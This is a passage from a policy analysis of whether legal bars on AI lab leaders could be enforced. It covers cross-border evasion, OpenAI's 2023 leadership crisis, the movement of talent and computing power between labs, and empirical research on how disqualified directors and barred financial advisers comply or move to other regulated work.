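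By September the founders were running Manus again, though it was unclear who would own it, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). China wanted to reverse the sale, not keep the founders out of AI, and the timing suggests that it kept them under the travel ban until the reversal was under way. Outsiders can't tell how much the ban added to the effect of the regulators' order, since Meta had its own reasons to avoid a fight with Beijing.

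An exit ban works only on someone who is in the country when it starts. British and American courts can take a defendant's passport before a criminal trial, and occasionally during a civil case, but they would be very unlikely to keep someone in the country for years to enforce a ban on being a director.

### The founder of the example lab moves abroad

Suppose a British court disqualifies the example lab's founder for seven years, and an American court imposes an officer-and-director bar of the same length for securities fraud. The founder then moves to a country that recognises neither order and starts a private company to train new models. If the company has no real connection with Britain and does not report to the SEC, the founder has breached neither order and has committed no offence for which either country could seek extradition.

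Britain and the United States would still have some influence over the new company.

| What the founder has or wants | What the first countries can do | How the founder might respond |
|---|---|---|
| A British subsidiary | Prosecute the founder for helping to manage it | Sell to British customers from abroad |
| A New York listing | Enforce the SEC bar | Stay private or list elsewhere |
| British and American customers | Pass a law against selling models from a company that a barred person leads | Release the model's weights for anyone to download |
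| American engineers | Require a licence for their work, as in Chinese chipmaking | Hire other nationals |
| Advanced chips | Refuse export licences | Rent computing power in a third country |
| The founder's 11% stake in the old lab | Freeze the shares or put them in a voting trust, if a court has grounds | Sell before leaving |

Shares may be a court's strongest leverage over a founder who leaves the country. Delaware law treats the shares of a Delaware company as located in Delaware, wherever the owner lives, so an American court could act against a stake worth billions of dollars without the founder's cooperation. A judge who expected the founder to leave would be wise to put the shares in trust on the day the court imposed the bar.

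A country also has leverage over foreign companies and their leaders if they want access to its customers. Changpeng Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he still flew to Seattle to plead guilty when Binance reached its settlement. A country can also block an AI service quickly. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data in January 2025, within days of its chatbot becoming popular. Determined users can get around such a block, but large companies rarely will.

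Chip export controls give the United States strong influence over foreign AI companies because they cover many chips made abroad with American technology. If the Commerce Department adds a company to its Entity List, suppliers need a licence to sell to it. Officials must first conclude that the company threatens national security or foreign policy interests, and a bar on its founder would not automatically prove that. It is also uncertain whether enough staff and computing power would follow the founder.

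People who help a fugitive are easier to reach than the fugitive. Ghosn escaped from Japan to Lebanon in December 2019 while awaiting trial, and Lebanon does not extradite its citizens. But the United States extradited two Americans who smuggled him out, and a Japanese court imprisoned both. Helping a barred founder run a lawful foreign company, though, would be a crime only if a new law made it one.

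Most measures that would hurt the new company require a new decision by ministers or officials, so the founder could expect some time to build it before anyone acted. A small country that wanted a frontier lab might offer the founder money and electricity as well as refuge.

### Objections to reaching across borders

The oldest objection is that one country has no right to decide who runs companies in another. Governments have passed laws to resist this. The EU forbids its companies to comply with certain American sanctions, and a 2021 Chinese law lets Chinese citizens and organisations sue those who help carry out foreign measures against them. A lab's supplier could then break one country's law by obeying another's. The objection is strong against a rule that covers a foreign company's business everywhere, but much weaker against one that only sets conditions for selling in the regulating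 country's own market.

If countries recognise each other's bars, a government could bar a critic or business rival of its leaders and rely on other countries to enforce the bar. Automatic recognition would make this easy. The Australian approach is better, since a judge has to find the foreign disqualification justified before it has any effect. The judge could also ask whether the person had a fair hearing, which matters if the foreign court decided the case after they had left the country.

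A ban on work can also violate human rights. In Sidabras v Lithuania (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Lithuania had discriminated against two former KGB officers by keeping them out of a wide range of private sector jobs. Those bans applied to a whole class of people, years after they had left the KGB, and had little to do with the jobs. Barring someone from leading frontier training after a finding that they lied about that work would be far easier to justify. The American chip rule is more open to this objection because it restricts people based on their citizenship, though they can apply for a licence.

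Courts have given ministers wide freedom over sanctions. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court upheld, by four to one, an asset freeze on Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman whom the government had sanctioned over his links to Roman Abramovich and his role at a mining company. The majority thought the freeze proportionate, while Lord Leggatt would have lifted it. A founder under sanctions could challenge them in court but would probably lose. This is a good reason to let an independent court decide on an AI bar before ministers add sanctions.

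Exit bans are the hardest to defend. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country. It binds Britain and the United States, but China has signed it without ratifying it. Governments may restrict that freedom by law where necessary for aims such as national security. A short restriction might meet that test if a founder was about to leave with the only copy of a dangerous model. Keeping someone in the country for years because they might do lawful work elsewhere would be hard to justify.

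## Staff, money and computing power that follow a removed leader

A removed founder who wants to start another frontier lab needs to secure four things at once: senior researchers, money, computing power and know-how, much of which is unwritten. In November 2023, one company offered Sam Altman nearly all of these within three days after he lost his job.

### OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and remove him from the board. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The four had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid" with them, according to OpenAI's announcement (2023). They relied partly on a report by one of the four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from later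 court testimony.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board took the chairmanship from Brockman but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

By Saturday, Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, was preparing to hire them. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers draw up the paperwork for a new company to house Altman's team, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Other investors pressed the board to take Altman back.

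Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Overnight, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday the staff sent the board a letter demanding that the directors resign and bring Altman back. More than 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed by an early count in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, and the final number was 745, or about 97%. The signatories wrote that they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed, although Sutskever had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, according to 6abc's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*.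 Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, was also trying to recruit OpenAI's staff.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Altman did not get his board seat back until March 2024, after a law firm's review found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

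Witnesses later testified about why the directors gave way. Helen Toner, one of the four, said Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave much more credible and "changed the calculus for us", according to Luciano-Adams. Sutskever said he had feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI.

Microsoft was unusually well placed to hire the team. It had the computers and already held a licence to OpenAI's technology and know-how, so the researchers could have resumed much of their work without taking anything from OpenAI. Nadella testified that he also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting their own company or joining Google or Elon Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft thought hiring Altman, his leadership team and other staff might cost nearly $25 billion, The American Bazaar reported.

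Fewer people would probably have followed Altman out of loyalty than the letter suggests. Employees had been about to sell some of their stakes at an $86 billion valuation, and a collapse would have made those stakes worthless. Microsoft could compensate them, and SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, written during the crisis, predicted pay packages of more than $10 million for people who had been at OpenAI for several years. Signing a letter is also much easier than changing jobs, and nobody knows how many would have left.

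### Dismissal compared with a bar

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but not to decide where he worked next. The staff could threaten to follow him only because he had another job to go to.

No regulator had found misconduct by Altman. If one had barred a lab leader in his position from directing frontier training at any company, Microsoft could not lawfully have put that person in charge of the new team. The staff could still have moved there under Brockman, so a bar on one person would have weakened their threat to leave without removing it.

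An SEC officer-and-director bar might have made no difference, because OpenAI was private and the head of a research team at Microsoft is not necessarily an officer of the listed company. If frontier training had required a licence, an order worded like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's would have covered both jobs, because it bars a person from directing the licensed work under any title.

A bar also changes whom the staff have to persuade. At OpenAI they had to persuade four directors, who could quickly reverse their own decision. A court would not lift an order just because employees had signed a letter. Staff might still lobby ministers, who might listen if the lab supplied the armed forces or a large part of the economy.

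### Musk's attempt to remove Altman and Brockman

Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018 after failing to get control of it. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given $38 million. He later asked the court to remove OpenAI's leaders.

He did not ask for their removal until 7 April 2026, less than three weeks before the trial. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), his lawyers asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and both men from their posts at the for-profit company. They argued that courts commonly remove a charity's leaders for failing to protect its mission.

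OpenAI (2026) replied that Musk was not entitled to seek a director's removal. It argued that section 5223 of the California Corporations Code allows only a director, a minimum number of the charity's members or the state's Attorney General to do so. The Attorney General had brought both of the cases that Musk cited.

On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury therefore did not consider whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

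Even a complete victory would have removed the two men only from OpenAI. They could have accepted jobs at Microsoft, as they did in 2023, or raised money for a new lab. The case also shows a risk of letting private parties bring such claims, because Musk runs a competitor that would have gained if OpenAI had lost its leaders. Public officials don't have that competitive interest, though they have other interests of their own.

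### How quickly people who leave can build a new lab

Several people who left leading labs have started their own. Their experience gives a rough idea of what a removed leader could do.

| Lab | Founders came from | Early funding | Early staff | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, founded 2021 | OpenAI | $124 million by May 2021 | Seven co-founders | Cloud deals with Google and Amazon in 2023 |
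| xAI, founded March 2023 | Musk, formerly of OpenAI, with researchers from several labs | About $135 million by December 2023; $6 billion in May 2024 | About a dozen at its public launch | Its own data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips, running by September 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence, founded June 2024 | Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI | $1 billion within three months; $3 billion in total by April 2025 | About 20 in early 2025 | Google's AI chips, from April 2025 |
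| Thinking Machines Lab, launched February 2025 | Murati, formerly of OpenAI | $2 billion within five months | About 30 at launch | An agreement with Nvidia in March 2026 for at least a gigawatt of new systems, starting in 2027 |

Investors now fund people who leave leading AI labs faster and with more money than they did when Anthropic raised its first $124 million. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving, and his new company, AMI Labs, had raised about $1 billion by the following March without a product to sell. David Silver, who left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, raised a similar sum that spring, also without a product.

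Money alone has not been enough to reach the frontier. Anthropic reached it in about three years, when Claude 3 Opus matched or beat OpenAI's best public model on many tests in March 2024. xAI came close in about two years with Grok 3 in February 2025, although by late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Neither Safe Superintelligence nor Thinking Machines Lab had released a comparable model by then. Safe Superintelligence publishes too little for outsiders to judge its progress.

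Both successful labs eventually obtained enormous computing power. They also started when the leading models were much cheaper to match, so a founder starting in 2026 might need longer.

None of these founders had been barred, and investors might avoid someone a regulator had caught faking safety results. But regulatory trouble does not always deter investors. Parker Conrad resigned in 2016 as chief executive of Zenefits, an American company that sold health insurance to small businesses, after it had let unlicensed staff sell policies. He had written software that helped employees cut short the training California required. He founded Rippling the same year. In 2017 he paid more than $500,000 to settle SEC claims that he had misled Zenefits' investors, without admitting or denying the claims. By 2025 investors valued Rippling at $16.8 billion.

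The founder of the example lab might not need investors, because a stake worth perhaps $33 billion is more than Microsoft expected to spend on Altman and his colleagues. Selling or borrowing against so many shares would take time, and a court could freeze them, but it is still much harder to cut off a very rich founder's funding than an ordinary executive's.

### Researchers who move between labs and countries

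Senior researchers change employers often. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology careers, reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. That summer Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for its new superintelligence group, reportedly offering some of them pay packages worth more than $100 million.

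New labs lose people in the same way. Daniel Gross, co-founder and chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta within about a year of the lab's launch. In January 2026, two of Murati's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, left Thinking Machines Lab and returned to OpenAI. A barred founder who persuaded 50 researchers to follow would have to keep them while richer rivals tried to hire them away.

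California law makes this movement easier. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop someone from working in a lawful profession, with few exceptions. Since 2024 this has included contracts signed in another state. OpenAI therefore could not have used non-compete clauses to keep its staff from joining Microsoft. English courts enforce such clauses if they are reasonable, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was keeping some British staff out of rival labs for up to a year on full pay.

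Section 16600 applies to contracts, so it would not prevent a legislature from creating a bar or a court from imposing one. It would hinder a private deal in which a departing founder promised the lab not to compete. Under one exception, an owner who sells their whole stake in a business can promise the buyer not to start a similar one nearby. A founder could use this exception in a settlement only by selling all their shares.

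Trade secret law restricts what information people can take with them, but it is a weak substitute for a bar. xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets through a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li. A federal judge dismissed the case on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). It was the second dismissal, and OpenAI then asked xAI to pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees (Stanciuc, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026). xAI has appealed (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

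A founder can do a lot of damage without copying any files, because someone who remembers which approaches failed can save a new lab months of experiments. A court cannot easily take that knowledge away.

Moving a team abroad is harder than moving it across San Francisco. A researcher with children at school in California, or one who is waiting for American residency, may refuse to follow a founder to the Gulf at almost any salary. But many leading researchers have already moved country once for their careers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the most accomplished fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China but only 28% worked there, while 42% worked in the United States. Some go back. Yao Shunyu, a researcher at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent in 2025.

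### Liang Mong-song's ban from Samsung

A case in the chip industry shows what happened when a court barred one expert from working for one employer. Liang Mong-song was a senior research director at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He left in 2009 and taught at a South Korean university with close links to Samsung. In July 2011, a few months after his two-year non-compete agreement with TSMC expired, he formally joined Samsung's chip business.

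TSMC sued him in Taiwan, arguing that he would inevitably give away its secrets. In 2014 Taiwan's Intellectual Property Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, although his contract no longer prevented him from working there. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in August 2015.

By the time of the 2014 ruling, Liang had been at Samsung for almost three years. Samsung began mass-producing chips with its 14-nanometre process in early 2015, some months before TSMC's rival process reached full production. Many people in the industry gave Liang much of the credit, although thousands of engineers worked on the process and nobody can separate out his share.

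In October 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. This did not violate the ban, which applied only to Samsung and had expired almost two years earlier. SMIC was then struggling to make 28-nanometre chips in volume. It started producing 14-nanometre chips in 2019, and by 2023 it was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone despite American export controls. Taiwan may have had more reason to worry about his work at SMIC than at Samsung.

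The ban kept Liang from openly working for TSMC's closest rival for about a year and a half. Other engineers may also have taken it as a warning that TSMC would sue. The ban could not undo what he had already taught Samsung, and it did not restrict what he did next.

Liang's case was about protecting a former employer's secrets, not keeping a dangerous person out of the industry. But its timing matters for AI, because a bar that starts three years after a leader joins a new lab will probably come too late. By then, the team will have learned most of what the leader knows. A bar limited to one company can also send the leader to a worse one.

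### Whether computing power would stop a new lab

The best reason to think a bar could work in AI is that a frontier lab is hard to hide. A founder who wants to train a leading model needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, a building to put them in and enough electricity for a city. Michael Milken, by contrast, needed no equipment to give advice on deals after his ban from the securities industry.

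Very few companies can supply the chips and data centres a frontier lab needs. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon own many of the largest data centres. Every new lab in the table got its computing power from a supplier that knew who the customer was. xAI's first 100,000 chips, at roughly $30,000 each, would have cost about $3 billion, and a supplier would know who was placing an order that large.

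Computing power is scarce enough that even customers suppliers want to serve have to wait for it. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it diverted computing power from its own researchers. Thinking Machines Lab launched in February 2025, but its large Nvidia systems were not due to start arriving until 2027. A regulator that learned of a barred founder's plans when the founder ordered chips could have a year or more to act before they arrived.

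Cutting off a barred person's computing power works only if someone can stop the supply, and no general law currently requires a chipmaker or cloud company to turn that person away. A founder could also rent smaller amounts through several companies with different names. Smugglers have moved tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips into China, so determined buyers can evade even strict controls, although they usually pay more and wait longer.

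Scarce computing power does not stop a founder who joins a company that already has plenty. Altman, for example, would not have needed to buy chips had he joined Microsoft. A bar therefore has to cover the few companies with large data centres first, and start-ups second. Those companies are also the easiest to monitor and have the most to lose from hiring someone illegally.

The computing limit will gradually weaken as training a model to a given level of performance takes less computing power. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued through a five-year bar, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 180, so a training run that takes 100,000 chips when the bar begins would take about 550 when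 it ends.

The estimate is uncertain. At the slow end of Epoch AI's range, the computing power needed halves every 14 months, and the same run would still need about 5,000 chips. The Chinese lab DeepSeek gave a real example of cheap training in December 2024, when it reported that the final training run for its V3 model had used 2,048 Nvidia chips and would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. That figure left out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of buying the chips.

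Cheaper training would not by itself put a barred founder back at the frontier, because the leading labs benefit from the same improvements and spend far more. But a lab behind the frontier can still be dangerous. If a court barred the example lab's founder over a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a second model with the same ability would be just as harmful five years later, even if customers considered it outdated, unless society had developed better defences by then.

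AI systems that do research could make a removed leader less dependent on loyal staff. Labs already give AI agents much of their programming and a growing share of their experiments. If a team of 20 people with good agents could do what once took 500, a founder would have to persuade far fewer colleagues to leave. Investors' backing of Safe Superintelligence, which has a small staff, suggests that they already find such a team plausible, though the company has yet to show that it can produce a leading model.

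The founder would still depend on suppliers, because the agents need computing power too. The best agents also run on models that belong to the leading labs, which could close a barred founder's account. The founder could switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but these are usually some months behind the leading labs' models. For the next few years, a founder with money and a small loyal team will probably still need chips from companies that a government can identify. This dependence will be weaker towards the end of a ten-year bar than at the beginning.

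## How breaches are found and how often barred people stay out

How well a bar works depends on how likely someone is to notice a breach. A supplier would notice a barred founder ordering 100,000 chips, but hardly anyone would notice the same founder privately advising a friend who already has them. There is surprisingly little research on how many barred people comply.

### Registers and identity checks

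Britain's most basic check is to compare the names of new directors with the public list of disqualified directors kept by Companies House, which registers companies. By the late 1990s, Companies House was doing this and also checking that disqualified people gave up the directorships they already held.

Until 18 November 2025, nobody had to prove who they were when they registered a company, so a disqualified person could reappear under a different spelling or an invented name. New directors must now verify their identity, usually with a passport or driving licence, and existing directors had a year to do the same. The rule also applies to anyone with significant control of a company, which usually means more than 25% of the shares or votes.

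The Insolvency Service's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) describes an operation that identified about 41,000 companies with suspected links to organised crime, including some 10,000 registered at a single flat. Companies House has so far removed 11,500 companies from the register as a result.

Identity checks make it harder to use a false name, but they don't stop a real person from acting on a barred person's behalf. A barred founder's former deputy can pass the check under their own name, take the board seat and follow the founder's instructions.

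The example lab's founder would not need a false name. Because the founder holds 55% of the votes in the parent company, they would probably appear on the public record as a person with significant control of the UK subsidiary. That record would show that the founder had power over the subsidiary, but not whether they were using it.

Registers are also supposed to warn employers and investors, and some do this poorly. The Insolvency Service describes each person's misconduct on its *Director disqualification outcomes* page but removes the entry after three months. Anyone who wants the details after that has to ask for them.

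American listed companies do some of the checking themselves. SEC rules require them to disclose certain legal proceedings involving their directors and executive officers over the previous ten years, so their lawyers routinely ask candidates about bars. This works when the employer wants to avoid hiring a barred person, but not when a lab wants to bring back a founder it already knows is barred.

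### Complaints, whistleblowers and compliance reports

The authorities mostly depend on tip-offs to find barred people who work behind the scenes. The Insolvency Service opened a hotline for such reports in January 1998. By July 1999 it had taken 925 calls and referred 125 cases to solicitors, according to Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament.

Complaints tend to come from people who have lost something. Honda (2025) found that misconduct by American financial advisers usually comes to light late, but that clients react much faster when markets fall. Losses give clients a reason to look closely at their advisers. Nobody loses money when a barred founder quietly helps a lab train a better model, so this kind of breach lacks the usual source of complaints.

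Staff are more likely to know about a breach. British law protects workers who report a crime, and breaching a disqualification order is one. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, but a breach of a bar may not lead to a fine large enough to qualify for a reward. The staff who take a barred founder's calls are also likely to be the ones the founder trusts most, which may make them less willing to report a breach.

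An order can instead make the barred person report regularly on their jobs, businesses and sources of income. Some people will lie, but the lie may be easier to prove than the breach. Prosecutors might find it hard to show that a founder's consultancy work amounted to managing a lab, but easy to show that the founder left the consultancy out of a sworn report. Without a reporting duty, an agency may have to start by asking basic questions, as the FTC did about Shkreli's software venture.

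### Prosecutions for breach

The most recent detailed count of British prosecutions for breach is more than 20 years old. Between April 1997 and March 2003 the government prosecuted 841 offences and obtained 654 convictions, according to Hansard (2003). Prosecutions ranged from 109 to 174 a year. These figures also include the separate offence of running a company while bankrupt without permission, and one defendant could account for several offences.

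Recent figures are less specific. The Insolvency Service recorded 130 criminal prosecutions of all kinds in 2025/26, and Harrison Drury's *What the latest Insolvency Service enforcement statistics show us* reports that 81 defendants were convicted. Many of these were fraud cases unrelated to breaching a ban.

If about 1,150 people a year receive disqualifications averaging eight years, roughly 9,000 are under a ban at any time. Even if all 130 prosecutions had been for breach, the agency would have prosecuted fewer than 1.5% of those people that year.

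The other 98.5% may not all have obeyed, because the older figures left out cases brought by other prosecutors, such as the Crown Prosecution Service, and most tips never led to an investigation. In the year to April 2004 the hotline took 807 calls, some of them hang-ups. Officials sent out 166 questionnaires and referred 36 cases to the department's lawyers, and 25 were accepted for full investigation, according to Hansard (2004). The team that handled the calls had no power to investigate breaches, so a call from someone with a suspicion but no documents was unlikely to lead to an investigation.

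Prosecutors may also prefer to charge a barred person with fraud if there is good evidence of it, and the breach then goes uncounted. The cases that come to light are probably the clumsier ones, since someone who signs contracts as a director is easier to trace than someone who only makes phone calls.

The same problem is even clearer with the newer ban on people under British sanctions. In the ban's first year, which ended in March 2026, the Insolvency Service had no reports of breaches. That could mean that everyone complied, or that nobody was well placed to notice breaches.

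### Research on disqualified directors

Early British research focused on how officials ran the system. *The Insolvency Service Executive Agency* (1993), a review by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, criticised the handling of disqualification, and the number of cases rose afterwards. Ministers blamed part of the problem on insolvency practitioners whose reports were late or short of evidence. The Insolvency Service issued new guidelines and began visiting practitioners with a poor record, according to Hansard (1995).

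The audit office published a follow-up in 1999. Such reviews can show whether officials bring enough cases and bring them quickly, but they are much less suited to showing what disqualified people do next.

In a 1998 study for the accountants' body ACCA that relied heavily on interviews, Andrew Hicks doubted that disqualification did much to protect the public. Interviews can reveal ways around a ban that no register would show, but not how common they are. Some are legal. A minister confirmed in 1999 that disqualified directors could still run businesses on their own account, without a company. Few frontier labs could operate this way, because the owner would be personally liable for every debt and could not sell shares.

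*Banning Orders* (Hedges, Gilligan and Ramsay, 2017) analysed 2,777 bans recorded in Australia over 29 years. Of these, 1,992 barred people from managing companies and 660 barred them from providing financial services. 1% of the company bans were permanent, compared with 45% of the financial services bans. Temporary company bans lasted three and a half years on average.

Hedges and colleagues measured how regulators used their powers and did not measure whether banned people obeyed. Their results do show a weakness in how the bans warned others. The Australian register gave the person's name, the type of ban and its dates, but not what the person had done. For most bans on managing companies, the regulator charged A$38 for the document, and it had issued press releases for only about half of those bans since 2001. An employer who found a name on the register could not easily tell whether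 the person had committed a serious fraud or kept careless books.

There seems to be no large study of companies run by people who were previously disqualified, though it would be among the most useful evidence to have. A researcher could compare those companies with ones run by directors whom officials suspected but never pursued. In 2024/25 officials picked out 3,553 cases for investigation but took on only 2,412, partly because other cases had higher priority, according to the Insolvency Service's *CDDA submissions concerning Directors Disqualification*. The comparison would be imperfect, since the cases not taken on were probably milder, but identity checks should now make it easier to follow a person from one company to the next.

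### Managers named in American fraud cases

In *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) followed all 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible in 788 cases of false financial reporting between 1978 and September 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, most because they were fired.

This is the most encouraging figure for anyone who thinks powerful executives always keep their jobs. But it includes people who lost their jobs for any reason, whether or not they were barred, and it counts an executive who left to run a private company the same as one who retired. Penalties may also have softened since. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2018), a later study of 237 cases from 2003 to 2015 found that changes in enforcement priorities had eased the consequences.

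Karpoff and colleagues found that managers were more likely to lose their jobs when the misconduct cost shareholders more and when the company was better governed. For AI, these two factors matter more than the overall 93% figure. The example lab's false safety results may have cost shareholders nothing, and its founder can outvote everyone else, so the founder could easily be among the 7% who kept their jobs.

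### Financial advisers who change regulators

The best evidence on where barred people go comes from the US financial advice industry, where several regulators license overlapping work. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises stockbrokers, while each state licenses people who sell insurance. Both groups can sell investment products to people saving for retirement.

*Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2022) matched the records of about 1.2 million brokers active at some point between 2010 and 2020 with other licensing records. Of the 395,887 brokers who left FINRA's system, about 34% still held another financial licence. Earlier researchers had assumed that brokers who left the system had left the industry.

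About 16% of the brokers who moved into insurance had some history of misconduct, compared with about 7% of FINRA's brokers. Among former brokers selling insurance, 2.83% of those with a record had a new incident each year, compared with 0.22% of those without a record.

If the higher rate stayed constant, about a quarter of the people with a record would have another incident within ten years, roughly ten times the rate for people with a clean record. A ten-year ban on everyone with a record would therefore exclude about three people who would have had no further recorded misconduct for every one who would have offended again. Whether that is fair depends on how serious the next offence might be.

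In *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (2025), the same researchers, Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, studied two FINRA rules, proposed in 2018 and 2019, that made it expensive for firms to employ brokers with serious records. A firm hiring one might have to go through the same approval process as for a merger. They identified 4,062 such brokers and compared them with colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and year.

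The rules pushed many of these high-risk brokers out, and some firms began dismissing people before the rules took effect. But almost all of the change came from brokers who also had an insurance licence, and 98% of the high-risk brokers who left were still licensed to sell insurance. That figure is probably too high, because the insurance records covered only current licence holders and so would not have shown that someone who had given up both licences ever held an insurance licence.

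Most former brokers in insurance were selling products that could do harm. About 92% had a licence to sell annuities, which are often effectively investments, and fewer than 15% could sell home or car insurance. A licence does not prove that someone is working, but when the researchers looked up 100 of these former brokers at random, at least 60 were selling insurance, and it was unclear whether most of the others were.

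The 2025 study also comes closest to measuring how often barred people stay out of an industry. Its summary figures imply that roughly 1,500 of the brokers who left had a bar of some kind on their record, and that a little over half of these still held another financial licence. The study also describes a broker who lost his clients' money and, FINRA alleged, sent them false account statements to hide the losses. FINRA barred him in 2008, and the commodities regulator effectively did so in 2010. In 2022 he still held five kinds of insurance licence in Florida, where he had first obtained one in 1978.

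None of this was a breach, because the bars did keep these people out of the work the bars covered, but state insurance regulators let them do similar work. Customers had little chance of finding out about past misconduct. In 2022, Honigsberg and colleagues could find only three states whose ordinary licence search showed an insurance seller's misconduct.

| Research | Did it measure whether people stayed out? | Did it measure whether bars warned others? | Did it measure moves to other work? |
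|---|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office, 1993 and 1999 | Not well; mainly how officials handled cases | No | No |
| Hicks, 1998 | Individual accounts, but no reliable rate | Opinions only | Individual accounts |
| Hedges and colleagues, 2017 | No | Only what the public could find out | No |
| Karpoff and colleagues, 2008 | Loss of the original job, whatever the cause | No | Not in the main result |
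| Honigsberg and colleagues, 2022 | Departure from FINRA's system | No | Yes, to other licensed financial work |
| Honigsberg and colleagues, 2025 | Departure under pressure from new rules | Partly, through employers' reactions | Yes, mainly to insurance |

### Whether the results apply to AI leaders

The typical disqualified director in Britain ran a small company that failed, is little known outside the trade, and may need to start another business to pay the mortgage. The head of a frontier lab is famous and too rich to need to breach a ban for money, but may badly want to for other reasons, including a sincere belief that nobody else can be trusted with the technology.

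A famous person who was barred would find it almost impossible to hide a new formal post. If a barred founder became chief executive of another lab, journalists would report it within hours and rivals would complain to the regulator. A low number of prosecutions would therefore be less worrying for AI leaders than for builders or restaurant owners, at least for formal posts.

Fame does not make private advice easier to detect, and perhaps makes it harder. A famous founder has many innocent reasons to meet researchers and investors, and can afford lawyers who know exactly what the ban allows. Milken was one of the best-known financiers in America, yet the dispute in his case was about the nature of his work on a few deals.

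Research on financial advisers found that most brokers who moved into insurance already had an insurance licence when they left, so they carried on with the part of their business that the first regulator did not control. This finding carries over to AI labs because a founder may also already own a chip company or an investment fund, or sit on the board of a foreign start-up. A regulator trying to predict where a barred founder would go next could start by listing the founder's existing businesses and roles.

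The rates of repeat misconduct are much less useful. They come from thousands of people who deal with many customers, any of whom can complain. A lab leader makes a few very large decisions a year, most of them in secret. With only five main lab groups, even a regulator that barred several leaders would have too few cases to calculate a meaningful rate. It would have to look closely at what the person did in each case.

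### Whether bars remove the wrong people

Some critics would say that bars mostly affect managers who are easy to replace. The Davis-Besse bans fit this pattern, since none of the five people barred ran the company. In a lab, the person most exposed might be the head of safety, whose name is on the test reports. A cautious head of safety who writes down every doubt creates far more evidence for a later case than a reckless founder who gives orders in conversation. If the head of safety is barred, the successor may have learned to write less down.

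Some research supports this. Executives at badly governed companies were more likely to keep their jobs after a fraud. Among financial advisers with a record of misconduct, women made up 22% of those who left the industry entirely but about 11% of those who carried on under another regulator. The 2022 study could not establish why, but employers may have been less willing to give women a second chance, in which case the people who stay out are not always the most dangerous.

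The best reply is that the objection concerns whom to bar. The US health department excluded three of Purdue Frederick's most senior executives because they had the authority to stop a fraud, so a law can be written to cover the people in charge. A regulator can also count a written warning in a manager's favour. The objection has little force in the example lab, because the person who lied is also in control.

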